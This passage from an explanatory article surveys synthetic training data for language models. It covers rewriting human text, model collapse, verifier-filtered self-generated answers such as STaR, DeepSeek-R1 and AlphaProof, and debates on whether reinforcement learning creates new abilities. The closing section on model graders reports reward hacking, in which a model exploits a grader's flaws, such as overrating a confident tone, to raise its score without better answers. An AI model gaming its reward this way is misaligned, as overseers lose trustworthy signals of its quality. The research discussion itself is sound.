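4. They trained a new student on mixtures of the human text and the rewrites, with total computing budgets equal to between 3 and 24 passes over the human text.

Mixtures of human text and rewrites beat the best run on human text alone at all four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest. At the largest budget, the loss of a model trained only on the human text, repeated many times, rose from a low of 1.241 bits per byte to 1.512 by the end of training, because the model had begun to memorise the text. The mixture with 71% rewrites reached about 1.165. Calculated from the budget, that mixture amounts to roughly five passes over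 the human text plus 58 billion tokens of rewrites. Training on rewrites alone gave 1.264, which is worse than training on human text alone and stopping at the best point.

This is the best evidence that a model can get more out of a fixed stock of text without a knowledgeable teacher. The rewriter had seen almost no text that the student had not, so most of the gain must come from restating what the human text already contained. The exception is the 7 million tokens from GLM-5.2, which are too few to carry much knowledge but could have passed on a stronger model's ways of organising and explaining information.

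The experiments were also small. Leading developers train far larger models on thousands of times more text. On question answering, the 3-billion-parameter model did better with human text alone up to a budget of six passes, and the smallest model did so at all budgets but one. Some rewrites contained arithmetic mistakes or invented details, but the researchers did not measure how many.

### Whether the gain lasts in larger models

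Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, expect the gain to disappear. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on repeated or paraphrased text and extended the Chinchilla formula:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D + \eta D')^{\beta}}$$

D is the number of human tokens, and D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens. The coefficient η is the value of each extra token relative to a fresh human one, from 0 (no value) to 1 (equal value). It falls as D′ grows, which limits how much paraphrasing can add, and in the fit this limit falls steeply as models get larger. At 20 human tokens per parameter, the fitted constants imply that unlimited paraphrases would help a 600-million-parameter model as much as about 70% more human text. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure is about 3%, and simple repetition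 does far better.

The 22-billion-parameter run, which Roberts and colleagues present as evidence against the projection, differs from the experiments behind that projection in both its training data and its test. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis held the stock of human text fixed and tested on more text from the same collection. The 22-billion-parameter student had all the human text it could use, and its test included code and social media that its human text barely covered. On ordinary web pages, where the comparison is closest, the rewrites gave it almost no improvement. The projection could still be wrong, because it extends a fit to models more than ten times larger than any that Qin's team trained, but nobody has yet tested it directly.

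How much rewriting helps may depend partly on what the rewriter writes. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text and rewrites of it by an 8-billion-parameter model. Plain rewriting improved the smaller model's predictions of the same kind of web text, but the gain levelled off at about 32 rewrites per document, where it was equivalent to having 1.48 times as much human text. When the larger model instead inserted explanations between the parts of each document, the gain was equivalent to having 1.80 times as much and showed less sign of levelling off.

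Yang and colleagues move further from paraphrase with synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. They find pairs of related documents in the human collection, such as a research paper and a program that implements it, and train a model to write the second document given the first. The model then writes new related documents for those throughout the collection. For example, it wrote an essay on espresso machines from a real page comparing coffee houses in San Diego.

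They compared this with repeating the human text 20 times and with a model that had up to 20 times more human text. In the smallest test, with 200 billion training tokens, the model with more human text trained on fresh text throughout, and the method achieved 42% of that model's gain in question-answering accuracy. With a trillion training tokens, the method achieved 48% of the gain at 3 billion parameters and 58% at 6 billion. In those two tests, the model with more human text had 482 billion different tokens and trained on them about twice, which should be nearly as good as fresh text.

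The larger model benefited more, the opposite of the trend in the paraphrasing fit. However, the 58% gain is only 1.3 percentage points of accuracy, and on held-out web text the method helped less than a third as much as more human text did. About 6.5% of the 6-billion-parameter model's synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 1.8% of real documents.

### Model collapse

All of these experiments generate text from human documents once or a few times. Model collapse is a danger when each model in a series trains on the previous model's output.

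If a rare dialect word appears on one of 100 pages, a model that learns the frequencies perfectly will write new pages that each have a 1% chance of containing it. The chance that 100 new pages all lack the word is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the word is missing, a model trained only on those pages cannot bring it back. The chance of loss rises to about 53% by the second generation and over 80% by the tenth. Common words survive, so the text still looks normal while its variety shrinks. Real models also make mistakes in learning, which add to the loss.

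In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a successor on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the human text in every generation, the model got only slightly worse.

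Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that the main experiment had discarded the human data at each step, which developers have no reason to do. They analysed linear regression, a simple statistical model that allows an exact calculation. Let ε be the error of the first model, trained only on real data. If each generation's output replaces the previous data, the error after n generations is nε, which grows without limit. If the output joins a pile that still includes the real data, the error is at most

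$$\varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,\varepsilon$$

The terms shrink because each new batch is a smaller share of the accumulated data. In small language models trained on children's stories, loss likewise rose when generated stories replaced the originals, but not when the generated stories were added to the originals. In the dialect example, accumulation keeps the page with the rare word in the collection permanently.

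The bound means that models cannot keep getting worse without limit, but it does not guarantee any improvement. In the regression, the later models are up to 65% worse than the first. Any benefit from rewriting has to come from making the text easier to learn or from knowledge the rewriter adds.

In practice, developers mostly add synthetic data to human text rather than replace it. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on 8.2 trillion tokens of web text, code, books and synthetic data, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, gives "grounding in real data" as a principle of its pretraining text. Recent human text is harder to isolate because web pages now include a great deal of unlabelled model output. Roberts and colleagues dropped every page collected since the start of 2023 to limit how much of it they included. Older archives will keep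 their human text, but they don't cover later events. For text about those events, developers have to separate human writing from generated text or accept a mixture they cannot measure.

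## Generated answers kept only when they pass a check

A developer can also have a model write its own training text and use a verifier to throw out the failures. This method needs neither a stronger teacher nor an existing document to restate, so it could in principle improve even the strongest model. The basic loop has four steps:

1. Give the model a problem and have it write many answers, usually with the reasoning behind each.
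2. Run the verifier on every answer. In mathematics it may compare the final number with a known solution, and in programming it may run a set of tests.
3. Train the model on the answers that passed.
4. Repeat with the improved model.

### From accepted answers to rewards

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of this loop with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They showed it ten questions with worked reasoning and had it reason through the 9,741 training questions of CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right choice, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the new model for the next round. The final model scored 72.5%, 12.5 points better than GPT-J trained on the answers alone and close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

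The loop stalls on questions that the model never gets right, because they add nothing to the training set. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this by giving the model the right answer as a hint, having it write reasoning that led there, and then deleting the hint. This weakens a check that was already loose because it tests only the final choice. With five options, a blind guess passes one time in five, however bad the reasoning.

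*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, uses the same verdicts but also learns from the failures. The best-known example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters on questions in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program gave each answer a reward r for being correct and for following the required format, and then compared it with the rest of its group:

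$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If, ignoring format, 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer therefore scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer, and it re-examined its earlier steps more often. Nobody wrote example reasoning for this stage. However, DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in the pretraining data included many answers from OpenAI's models, so the starting model may have learned from them.

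### What a verdict adds

The data processing inequality does not rule out these gains, because the check adds information from outside the model. Suppose 2% of a model's answers to a hard problem are right. Then 100 samples have a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, chance of including at least one right answer. Each correct acceptance provides log₂(1/0.02), or about 5.6 bits, of information, because only one in fifty of the model's answers is right. The gain shrinks as the model improves. An accepted answer provides one bit at a success rate of 50% and only about 0.15 bits at 90%, so a developer needs a steady supply of harder problems.

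The source of the added information depends on the verifier. An answer key contains information that people supplied. A proof checker may apply only rules that were already in the training text. In that case, generating and checking proofs adds the results of a long search, much as Stockfish's games do for chess.

Verifiers make mistakes. Suppose a model generates 10,000 answers, of which 200 are right, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 98 wrong answers, so only about two thirds of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts 3% of the wrong ones, most of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model never produces a right answer, even a perfect verifier will accept nothing, and there will be no data to train on.

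Davis Blalock, who writes a newsletter on machine-learning research, describes filtering as a form of rejection sampling. Statisticians use this method when they cannot draw directly from the distribution they want. They draw from another distribution that covers it and reject some of the results so that the rest have the right proportions. For synthetic data to be useful, Blalock says, the generator must have a reasonable chance of producing everything in the target distribution (*coverage*), and the filter must be good at recognising it. If both conditions hold, he argues, a developer can generate practically unlimited data. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) supports the need for coverage, citing a 2025 theoretical result by Foster and colleagues that, in many cases, reinforcement learning cannot succeed without it.

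A simple pass-or-fail check is only part of rejection sampling, because it removes wrong answers without correcting the proportions of the right ones. If a model solves a problem by a common method 19 times for every time it uses a rare one, the accepted answers will have the same imbalance. Over repeated rounds, the rare method can disappear, as rare words do in model collapse.

### How good the filter has to be

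In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested filters of different quality. They trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of five-by-five matrices. Its answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When the model generated 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices. The candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%, so the model's own ratings did not reliably identify its accurate answers.

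The researchers then trained new models on the first model's answers. Without a filter, even 10 million answers, 50 times the original training set, produced a model worse than the first. Filtering with a perfect verifier nearly doubled the accuracy. The new model outperformed the first model even when the verifier accepted about half of the wrong answers. More than half of those wrong answers were within 2% of the correct answer, which probably made them less harmful.

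Feng and colleagues also proved a result for a simplified case in which every answer is one of two labels and the training data is unlimited. The trained model becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below

$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

and gets everything wrong if the error rate is above it. Here φ is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and ψ is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The condition amounts to saying that more than half of the accepted answers must be right. A verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers gives a threshold of 99%, just above the 98% error rate in the earlier example.

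Their other large experiment used a collection of 307,000 news articles with human summaries. They fine-tuned Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on an eighth of the collection and then had it summarise all of the articles. Training on the eighth of its summaries that best matched the human ones gave better results than training on every human summary. This did not reduce the amount of human writing needed, though, because the selection compared each generated summary with a human one.

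The researchers also tried Llama-3 as the selector. Although it wrote better summaries than Llama-2, its selections were about as useful as random ones, and Llama-2's own selections worked better.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal mathematics has a nearly ideal verifier. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a small program checks every step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned from its own attempts to write Lean proofs.

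People have written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language. The team had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, many of them different versions of the same problem. A bad translation could still be useful, because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement. This removed the need for an answer key, but AlphaProof still relied on human work. Its network had trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs.

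The team tested AlphaProof on non-geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads. It solved 33.2% of them with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, and 43.7% with 12 hours. For the hardest problems, the system generated many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on its attempts at those. This raised the score to 58.3% but used an average of 500 chip-days per problem.

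At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Human experts had translated the problems into Lean, and each solution took two to three days. AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together reached a silver-medal score. AlphaProof's main weakness was combinatorics, where it solved 20.3% of past Olympiad problems, compared with 75.7% in number theory. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed stock of concepts, whereas research often needs new ones.

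AI systems have since solved research problems too. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the best solutions to optimisation problems (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). All of these proofs came with Lean versions. A Lean check shows that a proof is correct but not how the model learned to find it, so these results alone are not evidence for training on checked proofs.

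### Whether the training creates new abilities

Training a model only on correct answers that it already produces occasionally might make it produce those answers more reliably without enabling it to solve new problems. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that this is what happens. They compared *base models* with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

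The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the Minerva problems than its trained version.

Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose training raises the success rate on an easy problem from 10% to 60% but lowers it on a hard problem from 1% to zero. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 5.5% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve the easy one and would have a 92% chance of solving the hard one, which the trained model can't solve.

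Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the AIME problems it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six they could judge. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. But a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they allowed, so training on a teacher's text had extended the range of problems it could solve.

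Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced much of the improvement from reinforcement learning to a few word choices. They studied a 4-billion-parameter model whose score on 120 AIME problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% with this training. They let the base model write each answer but substituted the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. The few substitutions had large effects because each one influenced everything the base model wrote afterwards, and the answers became nearly twice as long. Still, the base model could evidently produce most of the reasoning itself. On arithmetic, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly found that training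 changed the model's outputs but not its internal representations of reasoning errors.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, think Yue's measure misses real gains. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each problem in every round. If at least one of the eight attempts succeeds, 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it narrows the range of answers. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the problems, average single-attempt accuracy on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

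Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although a larger number became unsolvable. This is some evidence that training produced new solutions, but a problem that the base model solves 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, so some of those solutions may only have been rare. Chen and colleagues then concentrated training on problems with few or no successes. At 256 attempts, the resulting model equalled or barely beat the base model on three tests. On the 2025 AIME it scored 63.3% against the base model's 53.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30.

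Under DeepSeek's scoring formula, the model also learns nothing from a hard problem if all 16 answers fail, because every reward equals the mean and every score is therefore zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by giving the model a few teacher-written solutions to problems at the edge of its ability before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The method brings back the need for a teacher, though only for a few examples.

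Greater reliability can also look like a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves steps a model can already do, and that the model then combines them into solutions it could not produce before. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 400 attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 59% of the time.

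The evidence favours Yue and colleagues on ordinary reinforcement learning with small models and a few thousand problems, but their conclusion is weaker as a claim about the method's limits. AlphaProof trained on vastly more problems, and its final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that training mostly sharpens existing skills but may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond what the base model can do.

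### Grading work that has no answer key

Mathematics and code suit this approach because a program can test answers easily and, usually, reliably. For essays, which have no such test, developers often use another model as the grader, sometimes with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria.

For general requests, DeepSeek had one of its own models compare pairs of answers and trained a grader on 66,000 of the results. The developers repeated each comparison four times with the answers in random order, so that the grader would not learn to prefer whichever came first. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, so that it would not learn to reward length. They still used the grader only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final stage, because they found that longer use could lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model learns shortcuts that raise its grade without improving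 its answers. For the same reason, they did not use model graders for mathematics or code.

The final stage raised DeepSeek-R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of general requests, from 75.6 to 92.3. Part of the gain may come from a closer fit to what model graders score highly, because a version of GPT-4 grades the test and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to build its own grader.

The earlier example of an imperfect verifier, in which a third of the accepted answers were wrong, is too optimistic because it leaves out reward hacking. Li and colleagues argue that faults in the wrong answers tend to cancel out in training if they are unrelated. But if the wrong answers share a feature that the grader overrates, such as a confident tone, each round makes that feature more common, and the grader's error rate rises above the original 1%. Li and colleagues expect a model to learn the simplest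 pattern that earns the reward, even when that pattern exploits a flaw in the grader.

Their main remedy is to keep the grader fixed while the model changes. They cite a 2026 Anthropic system for long-running tasks, which got much better results when a separate, unchanging evaluator judged the work than when one model both did the work and judged it. A fixed grader avoids the drift that Li and colleagues saw when they retrained a judge on its own verdicts. But it keeps any flaws it started with, and DeepSeek's experience suggests that a model will learn to exploit them during prolonged training.

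*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) uses no separate grader. The model scores an answer by its consistency with a reference answer, which allows partial credit and extends the method to questions where an exact match is too strict. But someone still has to supply the reference answer. For tasks without a reliable check, DeepSeek also relied on human annotators to create training examples, and it limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.
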